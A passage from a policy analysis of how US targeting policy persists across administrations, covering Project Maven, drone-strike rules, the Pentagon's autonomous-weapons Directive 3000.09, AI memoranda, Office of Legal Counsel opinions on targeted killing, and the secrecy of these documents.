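| Trump to Biden, 2021 | Cukor left late that year; the administration split the program in 2022; the corps used the platform in support of Ukraine | Palantir's platform, the Scarlet Dragon exercises and the move into targeting |
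| Biden to Trump, 2025 | Feinberg put the platform under one office and ordered permanent funding; the military used it in a large air war | Palantir's platform and several of the officials and officers behind it |

Stanley is the clearest example of continuity in personnel. He led Project Maven for part of Biden's term, and under Trump he runs the Maven Smart System's managing office, which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Newsroom America. Kurilla championed the software at the 18th Airborne Corps and then at Central Command. Brad Cooper, now Central Command's commander, was its deputy commander when he gave the keynote at an August 2024 event about the platform, which is listed on the page for CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024).

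This looks much like the network of managers in Glennon's theory. Officers and career officials carried the project from one administration to the next, and a few of them changed its purpose. But they did not have to bypass anyone, because political appointees approved the project in 2017 and made it permanent in 2026. That is closer to Goldsmith's view.

No president has opposed Maven, so its growth doesn't show whether one could have stopped it. The special operators in Somalia stopped using it for a time in 2017, when it was a small addition to their existing tools. A commander who stopped using it today would have to replace the other systems it has absorbed.

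## Whether limits on strikes and AI weapons last

Project Maven has grown under every president since 2017, but the rules on whom the military may kill outside war zones have changed back and forth. Trump loosened them in his first term, Biden tightened them, and Trump loosened them again. Critics of targeted killing often argue that new presidents inherit the capability but not the restraint, so permissions accumulate while limits disappear.

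A fair test of the ratchet, the idea that permissions outlast limits, has to track both. A permission that the next president withdraws is as much evidence against it as a limit that the next president keeps.

### Four sets of strike rules

Obama's May 2013 rules applied "outside areas of active hostilities", a category his administration never defined. At various times it included Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya. ACLU's *Trump’s Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill* compares Obama's rules with Trump's 2017 rules. Just Security used press reports to compare both sets of rules with Biden's 2022 policy, and Kokotakis (2023) summarized the 2022 text for Lawfare after the administration declassified part of it. Most of what the public knows about the 2025 rules comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

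| | 2013 (Obama) | 2017 (Trump) | 2022 (Biden) | 2025 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The White House, after review by several agencies | Mostly the agency carrying out the strike, with much less outside review | The president; the US ambassador must also agree | Senior commanders, without the White House |
| Who may be targeted | People who pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans | Members of any terrorist group that the US may lawfully fight and that is fighting it or poses such a threat | As in 2013, with a strong preference for senior figures | Members of officially designated terrorist groups |
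| Certainty that the target is present | Near certainty | Reasonable certainty, according to press reports | Near certainty | Not public |
| Certainty that no civilians will be harmed | Near certainty | Near certainty, but only reasonable certainty for adult men in some countries | Near certainty | Not public |
| Capture | Required if feasible | "Generally preferred" | Required if feasible | Not public |
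| Exceptions | War zones, self-defense, and other cases the president approves | The president can loosen the rules for an agency or a country | Iraq and Syria, self-defense, and other lawful targets the president approves | Not public |

The published rules do not define either standard of certainty as a percentage, but the difference between them could be large. If, for illustration, near certainty meant being right 95 percent of the time and reasonable certainty meant 75 percent, the looser standard would permit 25 mistakes in every hundred strikes instead of five.

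The ACLU and Just Security disagreed about how much restraint was left in the 2017 rules. The ACLU saw an open-ended license to kill, partly because the president could quickly give agencies more freedom on request. Just Security thought the rules were far better than anyone might have expected from Trump. Career officials had drafted them and had kept standards stricter than the law of war requires. This fits poorly with Glennon's theory, since the permanent staff seem to have been protecting a limit. But Biden's officials later found that their predecessors had used the latitude in the rules to apply a lower standard to men, which weakened the protection for civilians in practice even though it remained in the written rules.

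Obama had also weakened his own rules before he left office, not by repealing them but by exempting some places. About a year after adopting them, he began the war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria and exempted it from the rules. He later exempted parts of Libya. According to Just Security, violence worsened everywhere the rules applied in the years after 2013, though outside groups generally recorded fewer civilian casualties in those places.

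Biden suspended Trump's rules on his first day in office, and his October 2022 policy restored nearly all of Obama's. Just Security doubted that practice would match the text, because American officials interpret terms such as "imminent" and "feasible" more loosely than their European allies do.

Policy reversed again in February 2025, when Hegseth met the leaders of Africa Command in Germany and signed a directive that gave them more freedom to choose targets, as CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported. It was unclear whether other commands had received the same directive. On January 20, Trump had ordered the designation of drug cartels as terrorist organizations. If designation makes a group a permissible target, the administration can widen the range of people commanders may attack without changing the strike rules.

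### The military's case for faster approval

A defense official told Ceder, a reporter at Military Times, that military leaders thought Biden's White House was too involved in approving strikes, and that this slowed their response to fleeting targets. Fighters who stop at a farm for twenty minutes, for example, would be gone before officials in Washington could meet, though a strike on a militant leader who lives in one house for months could wait.

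The approval process could be long. According to a leaked study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, described by CBS News, commanders needed two independent kinds of intelligence and the agreement of seven decision makers, including the president. A single dissent stopped the strike. If each of the seven independently approved 95 percent of proposals, about 30 percent would still be rejected, not counting any strikes lost because the target moved during the review. Some of those rejections would rightly stop bad strikes, which was the purpose of the process.

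The complaint is reasonable, but it applies to fewer strikes than it might seem, because commanders could already order strikes without White House approval to defend American or partner forces in imminent danger. Neither Ceder nor CBS News describes a target who escaped while officials deliberated, so it is hard to know how much the delays mattered.

A president can speed up strikes by letting commanders approve them, yet still require near certainty that no civilians will be harmed. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the 2025 rules keep that requirement, but a senior defense official's comments to CBS News suggest that they changed the standards as well as who approves strikes. The official said the new approach could weaken terrorist groups faster because of its lower threshold, but that it also raised the risk of bad decisions and civilian deaths.

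### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons has lasted far longer than any of the strike rules. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to make failures less likely and less damaging. Its central requirement is that the people commanding and operating a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force.

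The "appropriate" level can depend on the weapon and the setting, and it does not require a person to approve every shot. A gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles may have to fire before any sailor could react, but a drone looking for people in a town would presumably need much closer supervision.

The review works roughly as follows.

1. The office developing a weapon decides whether it counts as autonomous. Some types are exempt from senior review, including certain supervised systems that defend ships and bases.
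2. The developers show that the weapon complies with the law, with safety standards and with the department's ethical principles for AI.
3. Senior officials review the proposal before development begins and again before the military fields the weapon. Under the 2012 version, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries had to certify that it met 11 additional requirements.
4. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review.

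Before the 2023 revision, no part of the military had tried to get a weapon through the senior review, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. CSIS took this as evidence that the process was demanding. It could equally mean that nobody yet had a weapon that needed the review, in which case the directive had been in force for a decade without restricting anyone.

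The revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense reported that it added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to the same outlet. The Pentagon has since declined to comment on whether any specific weapon has gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), so outsiders can't easily tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

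Even a modest limit like the directive can be useful, and the military has its own reasons to want it. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, credited the directive with ensuring that autonomous weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, can be shut off and resist enemy tampering. Without those checks, a weapon might attack American troops, or kill civilians in an allied country, which might then close its bases to the United States. Gallego suggested that an adversary might try to trigger such an accident.

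Gallego was responding to Trump's order to update the directive by early September. The White House also required a review every year after that. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Horowitz was not very worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law. A Senate bill would do some of this.

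A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is misleading, because the directive allows, under certain conditions, weapons that can attack without further action by an operator. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) treats disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon as a serious gap in the policy. The update to the directive was still pending when Tan wrote in late July. No replacement appears to have been announced by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

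Most people also apply the directive to drones and missiles rather than to the software that directs them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should cover any software that can select and attack targets without a person. That would bring a platform like Maven under the review if the military ever let it act alone. For now, Maven falls outside the definition because an officer accepts its proposals, however quickly. The directive has lasted, but it mostly does not cover the largest change in American targeting.

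### Biden's memorandum and the meaning of "responsible"

Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security had a wider scope than Directive 3000.09. It stressed human rights, civil liberties and privacy, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. A companion framework prohibited some uses, such as taking humans out of a president's decision to launch nuclear weapons, and required agencies to assess and monitor high-risk systems.

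Trump's June 2026 memorandum withdrew Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", so it also withdrew the framework. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) said the old policy burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The new memorandum still requires AI to comply with the Constitution, holds commanders accountable for its use, and requires that people be able to monitor and correct AI systems. EPIC, a privacy group, objected that the memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect rights. Agencies were to write a new governance policy within 90 days, so some of the missing detail may be in documents the public has not seen.

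One of the new memorandum's firmest limits applies to suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or significantly change it without government approval. The Pentagon had already moved in this direction in January 2026, when it told vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

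The meaning of "Responsible AI" changed in a similar way, though the name lasted through two changes of president. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), traces the term's history. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, under Trump, and Biden's deputy defense secretary reaffirmed them in May 2021. A 2022 plan divided the work of applying them into 64 tasks. Under Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, Responsible AI came to include removing a restraint, by using models free from company policies that might limit lawful military uses.

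### Limits that need people

Some limits depend more on having enough people to apply them than on a rule. Lloyd Austin, Biden's defense secretary, ordered a 90-day review after the Kabul strike of August 2021 and reporting on an earlier strike in Syria that may have killed up to 80 civilians. The review led to the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022, which added offices, staff and procedures to prevent civilian deaths and investigate them properly. Just Security welcomed the plan but was unsure whether it would change how commanders think.

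Congress wrote one part of the plan, a center of expertise on protecting civilians, into law that December. In early 2025 Hegseth's Pentagon nevertheless moved to close the center and the policy office that worked on the subject. A statute requiring such a center does not guarantee that it has enough staff. In June 2026 Gallego asked Hegseth whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and develops drones for the whole military, had anyone dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He had received no answer when NOTUS published its article the following week.

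Independent testing has shrunk in much the same way. In 1983 Congress created an office in the Pentagon to check whether weapons work under realistic conditions, so that the people buying a weapon would not be the only ones judging it. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 46, arguing that much of its work was redundant. Directive 3000.09 relies on rigorous testing, so the cut could weaken the directive even if its text stays the same.

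The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division has also struggled to find staff. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the department authorized ten posts in 2023, but only three were filled in February 2026 and the rest will probably stay empty. GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon agreed with GAO that it should deal with the staff shortage, but had not done so by October 22.

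In a January speech that NPR quotes, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The administration had already fired the top military lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force in February 2025. Hegseth said he wanted no "roadblocks" to the president's orders, according to CBS News. Officers in those posts advise commanders on whether their orders are lawful, so the dismissals may well have made their successors more cautious about objecting.

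### How long each policy lasted

| Policy | In force | Changes of president survived | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | November 2012 to now | Three | Revised in 2023; new version overdue |
| 2013 strike rules | May 2013 to 2017 | One, for less than a year | Trump replaced them |
| 2017 strike rules | 2017 to January 2021 | None | Biden suspended them on his first day |
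| AI ethical principles | February 2020 to now | Two | The department has partly redefined "Responsible AI" |
| Civilian-harm plan | August 2022 to 2025, in effect | One, for a few months | The Pentagon moved to close its main offices |
| 2022 strike rules | October 2022 to February 2025 | One, for about a month | Hegseth eased them, at least for Africa Command |
| Biden's AI memorandum | October 2024 to June 2026 | One, for more than 16 months | Trump replaced it |

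The strike rules moved back and forth rather than in one direction. Trump's 2017 rules, the loosest with a known end date, were the only policy in the table that did not last a day under the next president. Obama's stricter rules lasted for months under Trump, though he exempted parts of Somalia during that time, and most of their content returned in 2022. This evidence suggests that elections affect the rules a great deal. The number of strikes in Somalia changed with the rules.

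The ratchet argument better describes the underlying power to kill suspected terrorists far from any battlefield, which has survived every change of president since 2001. All four sets of rules assume that the president has this power, and they differ only in how much care they require.

One explanation for the difference is that a president can revoke a limit set by presidential policy with a signature, whereas a capability has a budget, as well as staff and suppliers who would notice if it were cut. The Pentagon is seeking much more money for autonomous weapons. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it in the 2027 budget, some 240 times as much, according to CSIS. A similar request for civilian-harm analysts seems unlikely, although the $54 billion has not yet been appropriated.

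The explanation is incomplete because officials can also create capability with a signature. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 and wants it operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the officials setting it up plan to ask Congress for special powers, but wrote that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. Hegseth also cut the civilian-harm center and the testing office, even though they had staff, budgets and a basis in law, while Directive 3000.09, which needed only a Pentagon official's signature, has lasted 14 years.

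Whether a limit gets in the way of something its enforcers want to do seems to matter more. The strike rules held up operations that commanders wanted, so commanders had a reason to complain about them to each new administration. Directive 3000.09 mostly required weapons to be reliable, which commanders also want, and it had delayed very little by the time Trump ordered the rewrite. Seven policies are too few to prove this, and the directive may only now face a real test, as the Pentagon plans to buy autonomous weapons in large numbers.

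Limits also differ in how easily a later president can restore them. Biden suspended Trump's strike rules in one day, and a later president could restore the 2022 rules by signing them on taking office. Rebuilding a testing office that has lost half its staff would take much longer, because the government would have to find people who know how to test autonomous weapons and persuade them the jobs would last.

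## Whether legal opinions bind the next administration

Presidents have replaced the strike rules several times, but those rules only govern how a strike is carried out. The Office of Legal Counsel decides whether the government may lawfully kill the person at all, and its opinions can stand for decades. An opinion would lock in a program only if it required a new president to continue it. If it only permits the program, the president can still end it, although the opinion may make continuing much easier than stopping.

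### How the office makes an opinion

The White House or an agency starts the process by sending a question to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). If two agencies disagree, the office generally asks each for a detailed memorandum and shows it to the other side, according to a court ruling published by FindLaw. Whoever asks the question also supplies the facts, which the lawyers mostly have to take as given. *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'* (Maurer, 2026) recounts how this worked before the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Officials explained the facts to the office on December 22, and its head, T. Elliot Gaiser, signed the opinion the next day.

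Lawyers often give advice orally before they write it down. Ryan Watzel, a career lawyer in the office, swore in *Declaration of Ryan Watzel* (2026) that government lawyers had discussed the advice on the boat strikes several weeks before a deputy signed the written opinion on September 5, 2025. Watzel also swore that the original advice came before the president's decision to use force. If that decision was the July 25 directive, the advice came at least six weeks before the signature. The deputy signed the opinion three days after the first strike, but the lawyers had probably approved the campaign well before that strike.

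The office's written opinion on the 2020 killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani also came late. It is dated two months after the strike, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *OLC FOIA Electronic Reading Room*. Late opinions are a weak check because lawyers are under pressure to defend what the government has already done. In 2004, nineteen former lawyers of the office endorsed a set of principles that warned of this pressure.

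Maurer lists only three authorities that can override an Office of Legal Counsel opinion: the office itself, the attorney general and the president. In 2025 Trump issued an order that made the legal views of the president and the attorney general binding on all executive officials, which reinforced the custom of deferring to the office.

Bertrand and Cohen reported in *Classified Justice Department opinion authorizes strikes on secret list of cartels* that some Pentagon lawyers doubted the boat strikes were legal. Those lawyers could not overrule the Justice Department. One military lawyer told the reporters that the way forward was "just to eat it and put your head down".

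In lawsuits over access to the opinions, the government plays down their authority and people seeking their release insist on it, the reverse of what one might expect. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Judge Engelmayer in the boat-strike case that legal advice is "only one of many inputs" into a decision to use force. *Amicus Brief ISO Appellant* (2018) argued for the other side that the opinions are binding and form a system of precedent. Engelmayer agreed with the second view in September 2026 and held that the government had treated the opinion as its "working law".

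Both descriptions are partly right. An agency is supposed to stop if the office says no, but it still decides whether to act if the office says yes, as Watzel pointed out.

### How often the office reverses itself

In Columbia Law School's *The Role of Precedent in the Office of Legal Counsel* (2010), Trevor Morrison, a law professor who had worked at the office, systematically studied how it treats its own precedents. He found that many nineteenth-century attorneys general also respected earlier opinions. But researchers can count only the opinions they can see, which leaves out many about war. Counting reversals also misses cases where lawyers avoid a precedent without reversing it, such as by deciding that new facts make an old opinion irrelevant.

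Open reversals seem uncommon, though lawyers under both parties have made them. In 1989 William Barr, then head of the Office of Legal Counsel, rejected a 1980 opinion and concluded that the president could have the FBI seize suspects abroad even if that broke international law. In July 2025 the office reversed a 2022 opinion on federal money for travel to obtain an abortion. Shortly before, it had rejected a 1938 attorney general's opinion that presidents cannot abolish national monuments.

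The opinion on monuments stood for 87 years before a later administration's lawyers rejected it, so an opinion that denies presidents a power can restrain them for decades without binding them permanently. A reversal can also become a precedent. In approving the Maduro raid, Gaiser extensively cited Barr's 1989 opinion, which was itself a reversal, according to KEYT.

### From September 11 to Anwar al-Awlaki

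The 2001 authorization let the president use force against those who planned, authorized, committed or aided the September 11 attacks, and against anyone who harbored them. It did not mention "associated forces". Government lawyers took that idea from the law of war, under which a country that joins a fight becomes a party to it. The Obama administration defined an associated force as an organized armed group that had entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda and was fighting the United States or its partners. Congress used similar words in a 2011 law about detention, which gave some support to the view that the authorization covered these groups, although Congress never amended the authorization.

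By the end of 2016, the U.S. government had applied the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force to al-Shabaab, which formed years after the September 11 attacks. It had also applied the authorization to the Islamic State, arguing that the group had succeeded al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, even though it had broken with al-Qaeda.

The Office of Legal Counsel's best-known opinion on targeted killing concerned Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born cleric in Yemen whom officials considered a leader of al-Qaeda's branch there. David Barron, the office's acting head, signed one opinion on him in February 2010 and a fuller one on July 16. That day, Barron also signed the guidance that tells the office's lawyers not to depart lightly from precedent.

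1. Federal law makes it a crime for an American to murder another American abroad. Barron reasoned that the law covers only unlawful killing, and that killing an enemy lawfully in war is not murder.
2. Al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch was either part of al-Qaeda or associated with it, so the 2001 authorization covered its leaders, even far from Afghanistan.
3. Citizenship does not protect an enemy fighter. In 2004 the Supreme Court had let the government detain a citizen captured in Afghanistan under the same authorization.
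4. The Constitution did not require a trial first, provided officials had judged that al-Awlaki posed a continuing and imminent threat and that nobody could feasibly capture him.

The fourth step depends heavily on the word "imminent", which normally describes something about to happen. A 2011 Justice Department white paper, leaked two years later, set out similar reasoning and explained the term. Under that explanation, officials did not need clear evidence of a specific attack in the near future. They could treat the threat as imminent if a leader had recently taken part in plotting and had shown no sign of giving it up.

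There is a reasonable argument for this reading of "imminent," since terrorists do not announce when they will attack and the military may get only one chance to strike. But under this reading, anyone who is always plotting remains an imminent threat indefinitely, and the government decides in secret who fits that description.

A drone strike killed al-Awlaki in September 2011. Barron's legal opinion had set conditions for killing a citizen, and Obama's 2013 strike rules extended similar conditions to foreigners outside war zones. In the government's view, the law required less for foreigners, so Trump was able to loosen the rules considerably in 2017 without withdrawing any opinion that permitted strikes.

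Critics doubted the office's independence in these cases. Mittal (2015) included the opinions on targeted killing and on the 2011 war in Libya among those people cite as evidence of pressure to "rubber-stamp" presidents' actions.

### The president's own power to use force

The Libya opinion follows a separate line of reasoning that does not need the 2001 authorization. Under a test the office developed from a 1994 opinion on Haiti, a president may use force without Congress if the operation serves an important national interest and its expected nature, scope and duration fall short of "war in the constitutional sense". Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* shows how the office applied this test over three decades.

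| Opinion | President | Ground troops | Bombing | Why the lawyers did not call it war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, 1994 | Clinton | Yes | No | Partly because no bombardment would come first |
| Libya, 2011 | Obama | No | Yes | Partly because no invasion would follow |
| Syria, 2018 | Trump | No | Yes | Partly because it avoided ground troops, which are harder to withdraw |
| Venezuela, 2025 | Trump | Yes | Yes | The president "likely could conclude" that it fell short of war |

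In the Haiti and Libya opinions, the lawyers took reassurance from what each operation left out. Gaiser cited both opinions to support an operation that included what the earlier ones had left out. He also thought that even losing the entire strike force would probably not make the raid a war, and he compared that possible loss with the 40,934 American casualties he gave for Vietnam. By that standard, very few operations would need a vote in Congress.

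Later opinions rely on earlier ones, including those written under the other party. Maurer found that Gaiser supported the central claim about the president's authority with only two sources, the Libya and Syria opinions, and did not discuss the Constitution's text or any court ruling on war powers. The office was in effect treating its own past approval as proof of legality. Courts avoid these questions, so there are few rulings to cite, and Maurer accepts that the office has good reasons to consult its past work. But the office can extend a precedent many times without anyone outside the executive branch testing the original reasoning.

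Gaiser also left more to the president than earlier heads of the office had. In Just Security's reading, the office usually decides in its opinions whether an operation is constitutional, while Gaiser set out arguments and let the president decide. That reasoning would place very little restraint on a successor who relied on it.

### The released text and the secret one

Gaiser addressed the 22-page Venezuela opinion to the legal adviser of the National Security Council, according to WTOP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026). The government published it with heavy redactions on January 13, 2026. In *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*, Pompilio (2026) took it to mean that the raid was consistent with international law, but Gaiser had written that the office had "not reached a definitive conclusion"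 on how international law would apply.

The boat-strike opinion was still secret in late November 2026, when the ACLU was again asking a judge to order its release (Kalmbacher, 2026, *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses for withholding OLC*). The public knows about it from members of Congress who have read it and from unnamed officials, some of whom spoke to The Intercept for *Secret Boat Strike Memo Justifies Killings By Claiming the Target Is Drugs*.

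| | Venezuela opinion, as released | Boat-strike opinion, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | The president's own constitutional powers | The same (The Intercept) |
| Is it a war? | An armed conflict under international law, but not a constitutional "war" | An armed conflict with cartels, but not one that triggers the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution (The Intercept) |
| Threat to the United States | No intelligence that Venezuela's weapons would imminently be used against it | Cartels pose an imminent threat to Americans (Bertrand and Cohen) |
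| Lawful targets | Civilians who assist in "war-sustaining activities"; probably not Maduro himself | The drugs, because selling them pays for the cartels; the deaths of the crew are collateral damage (The Intercept) |

Two Democrats who read the boat-strike opinion have described it on the record. Their remarks appear in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (Stein, Kaufman and colleagues, 2026), a brief for the groups suing to obtain the opinion. Representative Jim Himes said the argument depends on an armed conflict with the cartels, which under the Geneva Conventions requires serious violence and opponents organized somewhat like an army. Senator Tim Kaine said the lawyers had misquoted founding-era documents to support their view of presidential power. Both men oppose the administration, but their claims would not be hard to check if the opinion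 were public.

The reported theory and the released text also differ on whether the crews are targets. In The Intercept's account, the military targets the cargo, not the people on board. In the Venezuela opinion, Gaiser mentioned the boat strikes and wrote that the law of war permits killing civilians who join in hostilities "such as by assisting in war-sustaining activities". That would make the crews lawful targets in their own right.

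Gaiser cited nothing for this claim, according to Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum*, and the military had previously acted on the opposite view. Before American aircraft bombed the Islamic State's oil trucks, they dropped leaflets telling the drivers to run, because the drivers were civilians even though the trucks were targets. Gaiser's claim could also cover many Americans, such as the contractors who supply the Pentagon. Later lawyers may not give much weight to a single unsupported sentence, but the OLC cites its own opinions and could cite this one.

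Gaiser opens *Proposed War Department Operation to Support Law Enforcement Efforts in Venezuela* (2025) by referring to the office's earlier advice on fighting cartels and writes, "We adopt rather than repeat their analysis here". That advice very likely includes the boat-strike opinion. If so, even the published opinion rests partly on reasoning that the public cannot read.

Nobody outside the government knows whether the boat-strike lawyers cited the al-Awlaki opinions. The strikes do not seem to rest on the 2001 authorization, so they probably do not extend the category of "associated forces" again. The legal arguments do resemble each other in concepts such as imminent threat, which in 2010 meant one man whom officials believed to be plotting attacks and by 2025 reportedly meant a secret list of drug gangs.

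### The golden shield

John Rizzo, the CIA lawyer who said Obama had changed almost nothing, called the office's approval of the interrogation program a "golden shield". Goldsmith adopted the phrase in *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield*, published in Executive Functions. He argues that the office's advice that an action is legal effectively protects everyone who relies on it from prosecution by a later administration. He compares this protection to an advance pardon and thinks it depends on three things.

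- The president has constitutional power to decide what the law means for the executive branch, and the attorney general and the office exercise that power on the president's behalf.
- Punishing someone for an act that an authorized official had reasonably assured them was legal violates due process. Lawyers call this defense entrapment by estoppel.
- Each Justice Department has an interest in honoring its predecessor's advice. If it prosecuted people who had followed that advice, officials would stop trusting the office, including when its advice was sound.

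Eric Holder's appointment as Obama's first attorney general seriously tested whether the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions would still protect officials from prosecution. Before taking office, Holder had called the CIA's interrogation program "excessive and unlawful" and wanted a "reckoning", and at his confirmation hearing he agreed that waterboarding was illegal. He later ordered an investigation but ruled out prosecuting anyone who had acted in good faith and within the office's guidance.

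Holder never explained the decision, so it is unclear which of the supports mattered, or whether any did. Politics alone might have led him to the same decision, since Obama had said he wanted to look forward rather than back, and trials of CIA officers would have consumed much of Obama's first term.

Even in Goldsmith's account, this protection has limits. It did not spare the CIA political damage, and it might fail if officials and lawyers had conspired to produce the advice, though he doubts a court would ever test that. Holder's promise did not cover people who went beyond the guidance. Rebecca Ingber, a former State Department lawyer, told The Intercept that an opinion does not provide immunity as such, but that relying on one in good faith would be a significant hurdle to prosecution.

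Rank also seems to affect who is prosecuted. Military courts convicted low-level guards who had abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, while the senior officials whose policies had encouraged the abuse faced no charges. The office's advice does not bind foreign or international courts.

Goldsmith also thinks the third support may fail. Trump's administration has shown little regard for what happens after it leaves, and Goldsmith finds it plausible that the next Democratic Justice Department will show as little. Defendants would still have the due process argument. They may also have pardons, which Goldsmith expects Trump to issue by the hundreds or thousands. A pardon would protect them better than a legal opinion because a later president cannot withdraw it.

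The protection from prosecution that an opinion offers probably matters most when a program begins. After reading the boat-strike opinion, Himes said its existence "feels sufficient to tick the box for military officers" who might wonder whether their orders were lawful. Without the opinion, more officers might have refused. But it gives a new president no reason to continue the strikes, and it may even make them easier to stop, since a president can end a program without exposing the people who ran it to prison. Obama did roughly that with the CIA's interrogators.

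### What a new president can withdraw

On April 15, 2009, less than three months after Obama's inauguration, the Office of Legal Counsel withdrew four opinions on CIA interrogations, according to an index by the legal research site Counsel Stack. David Barron, who would approve the killing of al-Awlaki the following year, signed the withdrawal. Jack Goldsmith had retracted one of the main torture opinions in 2004. On January 15, 2009, five days before Bush left office, the Office of Legal Counsel recorded its doubts about several others from the years after September 11.

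These withdrawals are strong evidence that opinions do not bind a successor. But they are unusual, because the interrogation opinions had leaked and become notorious. No administration is known to have withdrawn the al-Awlaki opinions, although the government released redacted versions in 2014 and critics attacked them. Lawyers seem more willing to abandon an opinion when a program has become embarrassing than when presidents still want to use it.

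A president can also leave an opinion unused. Biden inherited the legal reasoning that had supported Trump's strikes in Somalia but ordered far fewer of them. When Trump returned to office, he did not need a new legal theory to increase them again. Unlike an unused airbase, an unused opinion needs no upkeep. Permissions to use force can therefore accumulate even if presidents don't act on them, so each new president starts with more legal options than the last.

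### No public opinion on AI targeting

The office is not known to have published any opinion on AI targeting. None of the post-September 2001 documents in its reading room mentions AI, autonomous weapons or targeting software in its title, though many concern interrogation, detention, surveillance or the killing of particular people. A secret opinion could exist, but the government may never have needed one. The office usually advises on whether the president may use force and whether the people carrying out an attack would be committing a crime. Neither answer depends much on how analysts found the target. A strike on an al-Shabaab camp has the same legal basis whether a person or the Maven Smart System identified the camp.

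The Pentagon could shift much of its targeting to software without asking the Office of Legal Counsel for an opinion, so a new president would have none to withdraw. Software could still make the facts behind existing opinions less reliable. Barron's reasoning assumed that officials had identified the right man, judged the threat he posed and considered capturing him. If those judgments came from a ranking algorithm or a language model's summary, the legal argument would deserve less trust, even though its text would be the same.

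The golden shield protects people who act in good faith and within the lawyers' guidance, but an officer who approved a mistaken target after a few seconds of review might struggle to show that the facts matched those the lawyers had assumed. No published opinion explains how much checking would have been enough.

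## Whether classification prevents review

In early December 2026 the legal opinion on the boat strikes was 15 months old, and the public had still not seen it. Some members of Congress had read it, and a federal judge had a copy. Classification rarely hides a program from everyone. Voters may know for years that the government is killing people in a certain country before they can read the rules it claims to follow.

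The government has at times tried to hide the existence of its drone program and strike rules, as well as the contents of the rules. Until an appeals court ruled against it in 2013, it claimed that it could neither confirm nor deny that the program existed, according to the ACLU's *Details Abound in Drone 'Playbook'*. Trump's first administration later refused to acknowledge that it had new strike rules, and a judge told it to stop in September 2020, according to the ACLU. Those rules, *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), carried a marking that barred officials from sharing them with foreigners, including allies.

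### How long the texts stayed secret

The ACLU's pages for the White House's *Presidential Policy Guidance* (2016) and the DOD's *PSP FOIA Document* (2021) give the release dates for the first two sets of strike rules. For the 2022 rules, the table's count starts on October 7, when the ACLU (2022) responded to press reports that Biden had signed them.

| Document | Signed | Released, with redactions | Delay | Share of a four-year term | What led to the release |
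|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Awlaki opinion | July 16, 2010 | June 23, 2014 | 3 years 11 months | 98% | A court ruling |
| 2013 strike rules | May 22, 2013 | August 5, 2016 | 3 years 2 months | 80% | A court order |
| 2017 strike rules | October 2017 | April 30, 2021 | About 3 years 6 months | About 88% | Lawsuits, then a new president |
| 2022 strike rules | By October 7, 2022 | June 2023 | About 8 months | About 17% | Lawsuits |
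| Venezuela opinion | December 23, 2025 | January 13, 2026 | 3 weeks | 1% | The Justice Department's decision |
| Boat-strike opinion | September 5, 2025 | Still secret | 15 months so far | 31% so far | |

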